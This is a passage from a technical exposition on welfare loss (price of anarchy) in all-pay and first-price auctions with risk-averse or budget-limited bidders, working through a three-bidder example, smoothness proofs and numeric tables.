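The example needs two rivals because they keep each other bidding when the third bidder is absent. The bidders must also differ, because Parreiras and Rubinchik showed that nobody drops out completely when all bidders are alike, at least in equilibria where a higher value never means a lower bid and nobody randomises.

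### How the rivals bid

Suppose that the third bidder stays out. The two rivals are then in an ordinary all-pay auction with equal risk aversion, where a slight increase in the best bid gains as much as it costs. With U(x) = 1 − e^(−x), this condition has an explicit solution. If P(b) is the chance that a bid of b wins, the gain per extra unit of bid is P′(b)·e^b·(1 − e^(−v)) and the cost is e^b·[P(b)·e^(−v) + 1 − P(b)]. The factor e^b cancels, because with this utility the money already spent does not change how a bidder feels about the next gamble. Setting the two equal and multiplying by e^v gives:

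- P′(b)·(e^v − 1) = P(b) + (1 − P(b))·e^v

Let β be the rule that both rivals follow, F(v) the probability that a rival's value is below v, and f(v) its density. A bid of β(v) wins with probability F(v), and P′ at that bid is f(v)/β′(v). The slope of the rule is therefore:

- β′(v) = f(v)·(e^v − 1) / [F(v) + (1 − F(v))·e^v]

A rival with the lowest possible value, 1/2, bids nothing, and adding up the slopes from there gives every other bid.

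This rule is an equilibrium between the two rivals. Suppose a rival with value x bids as if his value were z. His net gain from raising his bid slightly has the same sign as 1 − e^(z−x), which is positive when z is below x and negative when z is above x, so his best bid is β(x).

For values far above 1, the terms with e^v dominate, and the slope is approximately f(v)/(1 − F(v)). Each extra unit of bid then divides the chance that a given rival outbids the bidder by about e, a cut of about 63 per cent. A bidder with a very high value is already almost certain to win, but losing would cost him his whole bid, and with this utility the pain grows exponentially with the amount lost. He therefore keeps raising his bid to make a tiny risk even smaller.

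When M is about 2 × 10¹³, the third bidder has a value of 10. The next table compares the bids in this case with those that two risk-neutral rivals would make.

| Rival's value | Chance that the other rival's value is higher | Bid if both are risk-neutral | Bid if both are risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 50% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Half of M | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.88 | 1.51 |
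| 90% of M | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.16 | 3.12 |
| 99.99% of M | 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.25 | 10.02 |
| M − 1 | 2 × 10⁻²⁷ | 1.25 | 31.5 |

Risk aversion hardly changes the usual bids, but it raises the rare ones far above the third bidder's value.

The proof needs this to hold for every M above 5, so it uses a simpler estimate. For values t between M/2 and M − 1, the term (1 − F(t))·e^t is at least 1, while F(t) is at most 1. The denominator of the slope is therefore at most twice (1 − F(t))·e^t. Since f(t) is 1/M² and 1 − F(t) is (M − t)/M², the slope is at least:

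- (1/2)·(1 − e^(−M/2)) / (M − t)

Adding this up from M/2 to M − 1 gives (1/2)·(1 − e^(−M/2))·ln(M/2), which is more than the third bidder's value, v3 = (1/3)·ln(M/2). A rival whose value is within one unit of M therefore always outbids the third bidder, unless the third bidder bids more than her own value. The probability that at least one of the two rivals has such a value is more than 1/M² and slightly less than 2/M².

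### Why risk-neutral rivals would not do

The example would fail if the rivals were risk-neutral. In the all-pay auction, a risk-neutral bid has slope v·f(v), so the bid is the integral of t·f(t) over all values t up to v. Over the whole range, this integral equals the average value, about 1.25. A risk-neutral rival therefore never bids more than that, however high his value.

The third bidder could then bid 1.25 and be certain to win. With a value of 10, she would make a sure profit of 8.75, so no loss penalty would keep her out. In the proof, the dislike of losing money thus both makes the rivals bid very high when they have a lot to lose and makes the third bidder afraid of those bids.

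### Why the third bidder makes no bid

The third bidder's best reply is to stay out if every positive bid has negative expected utility. Kesselheim and Kodric check this condition separately for bids above and below 1/16.

Suppose first that she bids an amount b between 1/16 and v3. She loses with probability more than 1/M², because a rival may have a value within one unit of M. If she wins, she gains less than v3. Her expected utility is therefore less than:

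- v3 − (1/M²)·C·b = v3 − 16·v3·b

This is negative because b is above 1/16. The factor M² in the penalty exactly offsets the low probability of the event she fears. A bid above v3 is even worse, because she would lose money even if she won.

If she bids b ≤ 1/16, she loses to an ordinary bid more than half the time. For rival values between 1/2 and 1, the slope of β is at least f(v)·(1 − e^(−v)), because the denominator in the formula for the slope is at most e^v. The density f(v) is above 1.5 and 1 − e^(−v) is at least 0.39, so the slope is above 1/4. A rival who bids at most b must therefore have a value below 1/2 + 4b. Since f(v) is less than 2 in this range, a rival bids at most b with probability less than 8b, which is at most 1/2.

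The third bidder must outbid both rivals, so her chance of winning is also below 8b. Winning gains her less than v3, so her expected gain is less than 8·b·v3. She loses at least half the time, and since C is far above 32·v3, each loss causes her more than 32·b·v3 of pain. Her expected pain is therefore more than 16·b·v3, at least twice her expected gain.

The next table applies the general opt-out condition to the example with v3 = 10. For each bid, it gives the loss penalty above which the third bidder would rather stay out.

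| Third bidder's bid | Chance of losing | She refuses the bid if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98.6% | 2.8 |
| 0.25 | 77% | 11 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 27 |
| 1 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 8.87 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 4.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| 9.9 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 9.5 × 10¹⁴ |

A fairly ordinary dislike of losses rules out the lowest bids, but not the bids that nearly always win. A bid of 1 earns a bidder a profit of 9 with near certainty, and only an extremely large penalty on losses makes her refuse it. The most tempting bid is about 8.87, which leaves her a profit of only 1.13 but has the best chance of winning for its price.

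If the third bidder stays out, the rivals face exactly the auction for which β is an equilibrium. Staying out is the third bidder's best response when the rivals follow β, so the three strategies form a Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

### How much welfare this loses

One of the two rivals always wins, so by the factor-2 lemma, expected welfare is at most twice the average of the higher of their two values. The higher value is at most the sum of the two, and each value averages at most 1.25, so expected welfare is at most 2 × 2.5 = 5.

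Kesselheim and Kodric give 4 instead of 5 because they take a rival's average value to be at most 1, an error Kodric repeats in her thesis. The error doesn't affect the theorem, which only needs some fixed number. 4 is still correct, since the higher of the two values averages less than 11/6, and twice that is less than 3.7.

The seller could have given the item to the third bidder for free, so the best possible welfare is at least v3. It follows that:

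- price of anarchy ≥ v3/5

Since v3 grows without limit as M grows, so does the price of anarchy. An all-pay auction with three bidders can therefore have an equilibrium that loses an arbitrarily large factor of welfare. The theorem rules out any constant bound that holds for all value distributions and all concave utilities. By contrast, for risk-neutral bidders who know each other's values, Christodoulou and colleagues put the worst case at 1.185.

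The welfare loss is still finite for each auction in the family, and the theorem does not imply that all-pay auctions with risk-averse bidders typically perform badly. The price of anarchy also measures welfare only in an auction's worst equilibrium. Kesselheim and Kodric show that there is an equilibrium in which the third bidder stays out, but they do not rule out a better equilibrium of the same auction in which she takes part and her rivals bid differently.

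The version in Kodric's thesis has the same three bidders and proof, with the calculations worked out in the main text. The thesis's overview attributes the unlimited loss to the second-price auction, but "second-price" there is a misprint for "all-pay". The thesis also proves a fixed limit on the welfare loss in second-price auctions where nobody bids above her value.

### The size of the penalty

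The example has to be extreme. If the third bidder values the item at 10, then ln(M/2) is 30, so M is about 2 × 10¹³ and C is about 7 × 10²⁸. The guaranteed welfare loss is still only a factor of 10/5 = 2.

Substituting M = 2·e^(3·v3) into the formula for the penalty gives C = 64·v3·e^(6·v3). The next table shows what this means for other values.

| Third bidder's value | M | Loss penalty C | Guaranteed price of anarchy |
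|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| 10 | 2 × 10¹³ | 7 × 10²⁸ | 2 |
| 20 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10⁵⁵ | 4 |
| 50 | 3 × 10⁶⁵ | 6 × 10¹³³ | 10 |

The guarantee of 1 in the first row is trivial, since the price of anarchy is never below 1. Raising the guarantee by 1 requires raising v3 by 5, which multiplies the penalty by more than 10¹³. The proved loss therefore grows only logarithmically with the penalty.

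The actual loss is larger than the proof guarantees, because the proof uses loose estimates. If welfare is just the winner's value, it averages about 1.83 in the equilibrium with v3 = 10. The best possible average is about 11, roughly 6 times as high. The third bidder contributes 10 of this, and the rare occasions when a rival values the item more add about 1.

The penalty is also much larger than necessary. The proof counts only rivals within one unit of M, but every rival in the top 0.01 per cent of the range up to M bids more than 10. The table of bids shows that a penalty just above 4.3 × 10¹⁵ would keep the third bidder out of the same auction.

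A smaller M lowers the requirement much further. The formula linking v3 to M simplifies the proof, but the example also works if v3 stays at 10 and M is only 20. Each rival then has a value above 1 about 5 per cent of the time, and the chance that one of them bids more than 10 is about 8 in a million. Solving for the rivals' bids shows that the third bidder stays out once C is above about 5,200. The winner's value averages 1.74 and the best possible average is 10.25, so the ratio is again about 6.

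A penalty of 5,200 is still more than 2,000 times the typical experimental estimate of about 2. A third bidder with C = 2 would want to bid against these rivals, since a bid of 1 would win more than nine times in ten and gain her 9 each time it won. The welfare loss also still grows only logarithmically with the penalty. With M = 20, raising the third bidder's value from 10 to 11 makes the necessary penalty about 2.4 times as large, because each extra unit she can afford to bid cuts her chance of losing by about 63 per cent. Kesselheim and Kodric note that the penalty has to grow along with the welfare loss, since limiting how heavily bidders weigh losses also limits the price of anarchy.

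## The first-price auction with the same bidders: why its loss stays bounded

The high-value bidder who stays out of the all-pay auction would take part in a first-price auction, because a bid below her value can never cost her money. Kesselheim and Kodric used this to prove that, however much the bidders dislike risk, a first-price auction achieves at least 31.6 per cent of the best possible welfare, so its price of anarchy is at most 3.16. The guarantee relies on their common scale for utilities, which Zhuang and colleagues dispute.

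### Bidding half one's value

Most first-price auctions with unequal bidders have no simple formula for their equilibrium. Welfare proofs avoid needing one by using only the fact that no bidder in equilibrium gains by switching to another bid. Roughgarden and colleagues give the simplest proof of this kind, in which risk-neutral bidders consider switching to a bid of half their value.

Suppose a bidder with value v switches to v/2 while the others keep their bids, and let p be the winning bid before the switch. If she wins, she makes v/2. If she loses, somebody else is bidding at least v/2, so p is at least v/2 and her profit of zero is at least v/2 − p. Either way, she gets at least:

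- v/2 − p

The bidder with the highest value, V, would get at least V/2 − p by switching to a bid of V/2, and any other bidder would get at least zero by bidding half their own value. In equilibrium, each bidder gets on average at least as much as they would by switching, so the bidders' profits add up to at least V/2 − p on average. The seller receives p, so average welfare is at least half the average highest value, and the price of anarchy is at most 2.

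The proof covers both low and high rival bids. If rival bids are low, the bidder with the highest value could win cheaply, so her equilibrium payoff must already be high. If they are high, the seller collects a lot of revenue.

Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012), in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, raise the guarantee from 1/2 to 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. They have the bidder switch to a random bid x between 0 and 0.632·V, with probability density 1/(V − x). A winning bid of x earns her V − x, and multiplying this by the density gives 1, so her average profit equals the length of the range of winning bids. If the highest rival bid is B, that range runs from B to 0.632·V, and she makes 0.632·V − B on average.

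Neither switch requires her to know anything about her rivals, so both proofs also hold when the bidders' values are correlated. The exact worst case for correlated values is 1 − 1/e. Jin and Lu's bound of 86.5 per cent is better for independent values.

### The smoothness inequality

Syrgkanis and Tardos generalised this argument to other auctions. They call an auction smooth, with parameters λ and μ, if each bidder has a switch available such that, for any values and any current bids:

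- total utility from the switches ≥ λ × best possible welfare − μ × revenue from the current bids

Each bidder's switch is evaluated with everyone else's bid unchanged. λ is the share of the best welfare that bidders would capture by switching if the current bids brought in no revenue, and μ is how much each unit of revenue reduces the amount they capture. The random bid above shows that the first-price auction is smooth with λ = 0.632 and μ = 1.

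In equilibrium, the bidders' actual utilities add up to at least the right-hand side. Adding the revenue to both sides gives:

- welfare ≥ λ × best welfare + (1 − μ) × revenue

If μ is at most 1, the last term is not negative, so welfare is at least λ times the best. If μ is above 1, the last term is negative, but revenue cannot exceed welfare because bidders who expect to lose on balance would withdraw. Welfare is then at least λ/μ times the best. In both cases:

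- price of anarchy ≤ max(1, μ) / λ

A bidder's switch may depend on who has the highest value, which she does not know when values are private. Syrgkanis and Tardos solve this by letting each bidder draw imaginary values for her rivals from the known distributions and switch as if those values were real. When values are independent, the imaginary values have the same distribution as the real ones, so the inequality still holds on average.

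### Why the proof for the all-pay auction fails

The proof of the factor of 2 for the risk-neutral all-pay auction has the highest-value bidder switch to a bid drawn uniformly between 0 and her value V. She pays V/2 on average. If the highest rival bid is B, she wins with probability (V − B)/V, so her expected gain before paying is V − B and her expected profit is V/2 − B. The seller collects at least B from the current bids, so the auction is smooth with λ = 1/2 and μ = 1.

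However, when the random bid falls below B, she loses and still pays it. For a risk-neutral bidder, larger profits when she wins make up for these losses, but with a loss penalty they may not. The next table compares the random all-pay bid with a first-price bid of 50 for a bidder with value 100. The second column gives the expected utility that each proof needs from her, which is 50 minus the highest rival bid.

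| Highest rival bid | Needed | First-price bid of 50, any C | All-pay, C = 1 | All-pay, C = 2 | All-pay, C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 28 | 12 |
| 40 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 2 | −62 |
| 60 | −10 | 0 | −10 | −28 | −172 |
| 80 | −30 | 0 | −30 | −62 | −318 |

The first-price bid always gives her at least what the proof needs. The all-pay bid gives exactly that amount at C = 1 and less at any higher penalty, unless the rivals bid nothing. A different random bid does not help if C has no upper limit. As Kesselheim and Kodric point out, zero is the only all-pay bid that rules out negative utility, and a bidder who switches to zero wins nothing.

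### Risk aversion costs at most another factor of 2

Their positive theorem covers any auction that is smooth for risk-neutral bidders, as long as the switches can never leave a bidder with a negative profit. The proof has three steps.

1. On the common scale, a winner who pays no more than her value is at least as well off as a risk-neutral winner, and a loser who pays nothing has zero utility either way. Since the switches never produce a negative profit, each one is worth at least as much to a risk-averse bidder as to a risk-neutral one.
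2. The switches therefore give risk-averse bidders at least λ·V − μ × revenue in total, as in the risk-neutral case.
3. Risk aversion at most doubles the best possible welfare, as the previous section showed, so V is at least half of it. The auction is therefore smooth for risk-averse bidders with λ/2 in place of λ.

The step from smoothness to a welfare bound doesn't assume that utility equals profit, so it applies here too. The price of anarchy for risk-averse bidders is at most 2·max(1, μ)/λ, twice the risk-neutral bound. The first-price auction therefore achieves at least 0.632/2, or about 0.316, of the maximum welfare.

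An all-pay auction fails at step 1, because nothing limits how much a losing payment can hurt.

The theorem doubles only bounds that come from smoothness. *An Improved Welfare Guarantee for First Price Auctions* (Hoy, Taggart and Wang, 2018) proves its risk-neutral guarantee of 74.3 per cent without smoothness, so halving that figure would not give a valid bound. Bidders with the kinked utility bid in a first-price auction as risk-neutral bidders do, so no doubling is necessary, and Jin and Lu's 86.5 per cent applies whatever the bidders' loss penalties are.

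The first-price guarantee extends in several directions:

- **Less concave utilities.** Kesselheim and Kodric show that the utility of a profit may fall below the risk-neutral level, as long as it never falls below a fixed share of it. If the share is one half, the guarantee halves to about 0.158.
- **Several items.** Syrgkanis and Tardos prove that simultaneous first-price auctions for different items keep the same λ and μ if the items do not make each other more valuable. The switches still cannot lose money, so 0.316 holds there as well.
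- **Learning.** The switch does not depend on anyone's current bid, so the guarantee also covers bidders who settle on their bids by trial and error.

In a second-price auction, a bidder with value 1 could bid 100 and win against a rival with value 100 who bids nothing because outbidding her would mean paying 100. Kesselheim and Kodric therefore assume that nobody bids above her value, and under this assumption they guarantee at least a quarter of the best possible welfare.

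The theorem also assumes that bidders know what the item is worth to them when they bid. If they learn this only after the sale, a bid of half the average value can lose money, and the proof fails for the first-price auction as well.

### The three bidders in a first-price auction

In the three-bidder example, the third bidder values the item at 10 and her two rivals nearly always value it at less than 1. In a first-price auction, she can bid 5, gaining 5 if she wins and paying nothing if she loses, so her enormous loss penalty never applies.

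She can do even better if the rivals do not bid above their own values. A bid just above 1 then makes a profit of almost 9 when it wins, and it loses only if a rival has a value above 1, which happens about once in 10¹³ auctions. Her expected utility in equilibrium must therefore be at least about 9. Since winning is never worth more than 10 to her, she must win at least about 90 per cent of the time.

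| | Average value of the item to the winner | Share of the best possible (about 11) |
|---|---|---|
| All-pay, equilibrium in which she stays out | 1.83 | 17% |
| First-price, any equilibrium without bids above value | at least 9 | at least 82% |

The general theorem guarantees only about 3.5 here, but it also covers equilibria in which a rival makes a bid above his value that never wins.

### When the size of the payment changes welfare

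Zhuang and colleagues do not put utilities on a common scale. All their bidders have the same concave utility function u, and welfare is the winner's utility plus the seller's. If the seller is risk-neutral and the winner has value v and pays b, welfare is:

- u(v − b) + b

Moving one unit of money from the winner to the seller changes welfare by 1 − u′(v − b), which is zero only when the winner's marginal utility of profit is 1. Competition sets the payment in a first-price auction, and nothing in the auction moves it towards the level where this holds.

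The simplest example is a single bidder with value 100 and utility 1 − e^(−x). She bids nothing and gets the item for free, so her utility is almost 1, the seller receives nothing, and welfare is about 1. If she had paid her full value, her utility would have been zero and the seller would have received 100. She gets the item in both cases, but the auction achieves only about 1 per cent of the best welfare. This share falls towards zero as her value grows.

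The previous section gave an example with the opposite problem, in which two bidders with value 1 and utility 1,000·(1 − e^(−x)) bid the price up to 1. Welfare would be highest at a payment of about −5.9, meaning the seller pays the winner to take the item. Zhuang and colleagues consider it unfair to judge an auction against an outcome in which one side loses, so they propose a weaker benchmark, the best welfare possible when neither the winner nor the seller ends up below zero. In this example, that restriction lowers the best welfare from 993 to 632, but equilibrium welfare is still only 1.

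They show that a fixed guarantee against this benchmark requires limits on how far utility can depart from profit:

- x/β ≤ u(x) ≤ α·x for every profit x, with α and β at least 1

When bidders' values come from the same distribution, the auction then achieves at least a fraction min(1/α, 1/(2β)) of the benchmark. When the distributions differ, the guarantee is half as large. For example, if utility always lies between half the profit and twice the profit, the guarantees are 1/4 and 1/8.

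When the seller has the same concave utility as the bidders, Zhuang and colleagues find that the auction always achieves at least half of the best possible welfare, and that this bound is exact. Welfare is then u(v − b) + u(b), which is highest when the winner and the seller split the value equally. Multiplying u by 1,000 now multiplies everybody's utility by 1,000, so the ratio doesn't change. In the example of a single bidder with a value of 10 and utility 1 − e^(−x), welfare is almost 1 and the best possible is 1.99.

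Their proof of this bound has a gap where bidders' values come from different distributions. It compares the average winning bid with half the average highest value, but a seller with concave utility may be worse off with bids that are higher on average if they also vary more. The bound is still correct, and one can prove it by comparing the winning bid b with half the highest value, V/2, in each auction separately. If b is below V/2, the bidder with the highest value could get u(V/2) by bidding half her value instead. If b is V/2 or more, the seller already gets at least u(V/2). Average welfare is therefore at least the average of u(V/2), which is half the best possible.

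### Choosing a unit of utility

The disagreement is about how to compare different people's utilities, which cannot be determined from their bids. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, point out that this problem affects every price of anarchy that adds up expected utilities. In their two-player example, tripling one player's payoffs leaves the equilibrium unchanged but raises the price of anarchy from 1.5 to 1.625. The smoothness inequality changes in the same way.

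One proposal is to multiply the players' gains instead of adding them, so that the units cancel out of the ratio. This requires every player to gain something in every outcome. In a first-price auction for one item, the losers gain nothing, so the product is zero whoever wins.

Ratios also depend on what counts as zero welfare, since adding a constant to everybody's utility changes them. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, argues that the natural zero in auctions is the welfare when nobody gets the item. Kesselheim and Kodric, like Zhuang and colleagues, are consistent with this because they give a bidder who neither wins nor pays a utility of zero, and the two papers differ only in their units.

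Kesselheim and Kodric's choice of units keeps the welfare loss bounded. On their scale, the single bidder with value 100 has a utility of 100 when she gets the item for free. The best possible welfare is about 194, so the auction achieves 51 per cent of it instead of 1 per cent. This share approaches one half as her value grows, so their bound of 3.16 on the price of anarchy cannot be lowered below 2.

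The bidders' behaviour does not require this scale, though, and the scale also depends on the bidder's value. For a bidder with utility 1 − e^(−x), it multiplies utility by 1.58 when the item is worth 1 to her and by 100 when it is worth 100. The same small profit therefore counts for about 63 times as much in the second case.

The winner's value for the item is an amount of money, so dividing it by the highest value avoids the problem of units. Zhuang and colleagues suggest finding the worst case of this ratio in future work. Kesselheim and Kodric's method already gives a lower bound on it, because the common scale can serve purely as a tool in the proof. Rescaling each bidder's utility does not change her bids, so every equilibrium stays the same. Steps 1 and 2 then show that average welfare on this scale is at least 0.632 times the average highest value. Welfare on this scale is also at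 most twice the winner's value, so the winner's average value is at least 0.316 times the average highest value.

This holds for every increasing concave utility function with u(0) = 0, including those Zhuang and colleagues use to obtain an unlimited welfare loss. Their examples therefore depend on how much the winner pays, while the all-pay example depends on who wins. In the all-pay example, the winner's value for the item averages less than 2 however much the third bidder values it, so no choice of units removes the loss.

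## When the all-pay loss stays limited: fixed penalties, standard deviation and budgets

Kesselheim and Kodric prove that the price of anarchy of the all-pay auction is at most 4(C + 1) if no bidder's loss penalty exceeds a fixed C. The auction also keeps a welfare guarantee when bidders subtract the standard deviation of their profit, and when risk-neutral bidders have limited budgets.

### A fixed loss penalty

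The proof is a smoothness argument. The bidder with the highest value, V, considers switching to a bid of V/2, and everyone else considers bidding nothing. Let B be the highest rival bid.

- If V/2 wins, her utility on the common scale is at least V/2.
- If V/2 loses, her utility is −C·V/2. Since B is then at least V/2, the amount V/2 − (C + 1)·B is no higher than that.

Either way she gets at least V/2 − (C + 1)·B, and the seller collects at least B from the current bids. Equilibrium welfare is therefore at least V/(2(C + 1)). The best possible welfare on the common scale can be as high as 2V, so the ratio of best to equilibrium welfare is at most 4(C + 1).

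The bound is loose, since at C = 1 it is 8 while the risk-neutral guarantee is 2. With the plain kinked utility, a winner's utility and payment always add up to her value, so the best welfare is V, which removes one factor of 2. Another factor of 2 disappears if she switches to a random bid, spread evenly between 0 and V, instead of V/2. Against a rival bid B of at most V, her expected utility from the random bid is V/2 − B − (C − 1)·B²/(2V), which is at least V/2 − B·(C + 1)/2. The price of anarchy is then at most C + 1.

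The last column of the next table gives the actual loss when two bidders with the same penalty both value the item at 1 and know it. Welfare then equals the seller's revenue, which is 2(C·ln C − C + 1)/(C − 1)².

| Loss penalty C | Kesselheim and Kodric's bound | Bound for the kinked utility | Two equal bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 3 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 44 | 11 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 404 | 101 | 13.6 |

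At the typical experimental penalty of about 2, an all-pay auction therefore keeps at least a third of the maximum welfare. With two equal bidders, the loss comes entirely from the pain of paying without winning, and for large C it is roughly C/(2·ln C). A ceiling proportional to C is therefore at most a logarithmic factor too high.

Much less is known about how often the item goes to the wrong bidder under a fixed penalty. In the three-bidder example, the proved loss grows only logarithmically with the penalty C, at about (ln C)/30. At the penalty that guarantees a factor of 2, the linear ceiling would allow a factor of about 10²⁹. That ceiling does not apply to the example, because the two rivals have the utility 1 − e^(−x). Each further unit lost hurts them about 2.7 times as much as the one before, so no fixed C describes them.

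The example no longer works if the rivals also have a fixed penalty. With the same kinked utility, they bid no more than risk-neutral rivals would, so the third bidder could outbid them for certain at a profit if her value were above their average value. She stays out only if her value is no higher than that, and then the best possible average value of the item to the winner is at most twice what the rivals achieve, however large C is.

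The loss is also limited when there are two bidders who know each other's values. A very large penalty for the weaker bidder makes the stronger one bid almost nothing, so the weaker one wins up to twice as often as with risk-neutral bidders. The resulting loss is at most a quarter of the highest value.

Closing the gap would require either an example in which every bidder has a penalty of at most C and the winner's value falls roughly in proportion to C, or a proof that the winner's value cannot fall that far.

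### Subtracting the standard deviation

Kesselheim and Kodric prove that when bidders subtract γ times the standard deviation of profit, with γ at most 1, both auctions achieve at least 1/16 of the best expected welfare. They measure welfare as the bidders perceive it, after subtracting the standard deviations. The best welfare is the highest value, because giving the item to the bidder who values it most, for certain, leaves no standard deviation to subtract.

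In the proof, a bidder with value v switches to a bid of v/4. Let q be the chance that no rival bids more than v/4.

- If q is at most 3/4, some rival bids more than v/4 at least a quarter of the time. The seller's average revenue R is then at least v/16.
- If q is at least 3/4, the all-pay bid is worth q·v − v/4 − γ·v·√(q(1 − q)). This is lowest when q = 3/4 and γ = 1, where it is about 0.067·v, slightly more than v/16. The same bid is worth at least as much in a first-price auction.

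In both cases, her equilibrium utility is at least v/16 − R. It is never below zero because she can stay out, so multiplying it by the chance that she has the highest value cannot raise it. Those chances add up to one across all bidders, so the bidders' total utility is on average at least 1/16 of the highest value, minus R. Adding the seller's revenue gives the bound. Bidding a third of her value and splitting the cases at q = 0.8 improves the guarantee only to 1/15.

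The guarantee exists because this penalty is small when losses are rare. The standard deviation of an all-pay bidder's profit never exceeds v/2 and shrinks to zero as losing becomes rare, so a one-in-a-million chance of losing adds a penalty of at most v/1000. With the kinked utility, the penalty for the same chance has no upper limit, because C can be arbitrarily large.

The third bidder in the earlier example has a value of 10, with M = 20. A bid of 1 beats the rivals described there more than nine times in ten. Even with γ = 1, that bid is worth at least 9 − 1 − 3 = 5 to her, so she would bid.

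The argument does not work for the variance. If bidders subtract ν times the variance from their expected payoff, a bid of v/4 that wins three times in four has negative value when νv is above 8/3.

The model also removes much of the difference between the two formats, because it makes first-price bidders stay out too. In either auction, a bidder with γ = 1 refuses any bid that wins less than half the time, even one close to zero.

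The second-price auction does worse here than under concave utility. Suppose that two bidders both value the item at 1 and have γ = 1. A coin toss that both can see picks one of them to bid 1 while the other bids 0. The high bidder wins and pays 0. The other would have to pay 1 to win, so she gains nothing by overbidding. Neither wants to change her bid after seeing the shared random signal, so this is a correlated equilibrium. Before the toss, each bidder's profit has a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 1/2, so her utility is zero. The seller receives nothing, so welfare is also zero.

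Yet somebody who values the item at 1 always gets it for free. The whole loss comes from measuring welfare before the toss, since afterwards the winner has a certain profit of 1 and nobody has lost anything. Welfare in this equilibrium is 1 − γ, so the loss is total only when γ = 1.

Kesselheim and Kodric also show that for every γ above zero, some allocation rule with a good smoothness guarantee for risk-neutral bidders has an equilibrium that loses almost all the welfare. Nobody pays anything under their rule. One player picks one of two items, and the other may take what is left or leave. The first player hardly cares which item she gets and picks at random. The second player then faces a free lottery like the one described earlier, which always gives her something of value but varies too much for her, so she leaves. Such examples made them doubt the model. Kodric writes in her thesis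 that it is "not necessarily the most natural model for risk aversion" in these auctions.

### Correlated bids and budgets

A budget limits what a bidder can pay, whatever the item is worth to her. Kroll and colleagues study budgets because advertisers set them for automated bidding software, which may learn its bids by trial and error. They assume risk-neutral bidders, and their results cover coarse correlated equilibria.

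A coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over everybody's bids, which may be correlated. No bidder gains on average by committing to some other bid before she learns which bid the distribution assigns to her. Bidding programs reach such outcomes if, in the long run, no single fixed bid would have done better on average than the bids they made.

Kroll and colleagues use a one-item all-pay example with no budgets and at least four bidders to show a loss of almost half the welfare. With twelve bidders, one values the item at 1 and the other eleven value it at 0.55. In each auction, a random draw picks two of the eleven and an amount z, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The first of the two bids z, the second bids z/10, and everyone else bids nothing.

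The strong bidder never wins. If she committed to a bid of b, she would beat z with probability b, so she would gain b on average and pay b, leaving her with zero profit. The other eleven also make zero profit on average, and no fixed bid would earn them more. The item always goes to someone who values it at 0.55, so the loss is a factor of 1.82. As the number of bidders grows, the factor approaches 2.

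Bidders would abandon these bids if they could react to what they are told. A bidder whose assigned bid is 0.6 can work out that her only active rival is bidding 0.06, and would cut her bid. The loss is smaller in mixed equilibria, where bidders randomise independently. Christodoulou and colleagues prove a limit of 1.82 for several all-pay auctions held at once, if the items' values to a bidder do not reinforce each other.

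First-price auctions lose less welfare. *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions* (Feldman, Lucier and Nisan, 2016) shows that when values are known, every correlated equilibrium gives the item to the bidder who values it most. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, welfare can fall to 63 per cent of the highest value, or 81 per cent if nobody bids above her value.

When bidders have budgets, Kroll and colleagues measure liquid welfare, which adds up each bidder's average value from the auction or her budget, whichever is smaller. They cap the value at the budget because a bidder who cannot pay has no way of showing how much she wants the item. The price of anarchy is the best possible liquid welfare divided by the liquid welfare of the worst equilibrium.

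| Worst coarse correlated equilibrium, one item | First-price | All-pay |
|---|---|---|
| No budgets | 1.58 | 2 |
| Budgets, liquid welfare | 2.19 | 3 |

All four figures are exact. In the all-pay auction with budgets, even mixed equilibria come arbitrarily close to 3. Suppose Ana values the item at 100 and has a budget of 1/2, while Ben values it at 1 and has no budget limit. Ana's bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Ben bids 0 with 99 per cent probability and otherwise bids like Ana. This is the usual all-pay equilibrium for these values, and Ana's average payment is 1/2, exactly her budget.

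Ana wins 99.5 per cent of the time, but her contribution to liquid welfare is capped at 1/2. Ben adds 0.005, for a total of 0.505. The best possible total is 1.495, which the seller could reach by giving the item to Ana with probability 0.005 and to Ben otherwise. The ratio of the two totals is 2.96, and it approaches 3 as Ana's value grows. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol produced the first versions of this example and the one with the random draw, and Kroll and colleagues checked and rewrote them.

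The loss in this example depends entirely on how it is measured. In equilibrium, the bidder who values the item at 100 nearly always wins it, while in the "best" outcome the bidder who values it at 1 nearly always does.

The matching upper bounds come from a different switch, in which a bidder draws a bid from the same distribution as the highest rival bid and adds a tiny amount. She then wins at least half the time and pays about the average highest rival bid, so she gets at least about v/2 minus that average. If this would cost more than her budget allows, she makes the bid only some of the time. Without budgets, this gives the factor of 2. With budgets, some bidders may already contribute their full budget, and their best possible contribution is no larger. The proof counts this contribution once, in addition to up to twice what bidders pay, which raises the factor to 3.

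Here a budget limits a bidder's average payment, so Ana may sometimes pay nearly 1. If she instead has a hard budget, which she can never exceed, Ben can win for certain by bidding 1/2, provided ties go to him. In equilibrium he makes this bid 99.5 per cent of the time, and Ana wins only about one auction in 800. The average value of the item to the winner drops from 99.5 to about 1.1. A first-price auction has the same problem, since Ben can also win it by bidding 1/2. With hard budgets, there is therefore no general limit on how much of the winner's value can be lost in either format, and researchers compare equilibria with a benchmark that caps each bidder's contribution at her budget.

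Syrgkanis and Tardos had already used such a benchmark for risk-neutral bidders. Kesselheim and Kodric extend it to risk-averse bidders with hard budgets, and the first-price auction keeps its guarantee of 31.6 per cent. The all-pay auction has no guarantee, because the three-bidder example still applies when budgets are too large to matter.

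## Losses measured against expectations: when bidders stay out and when all-pay helps

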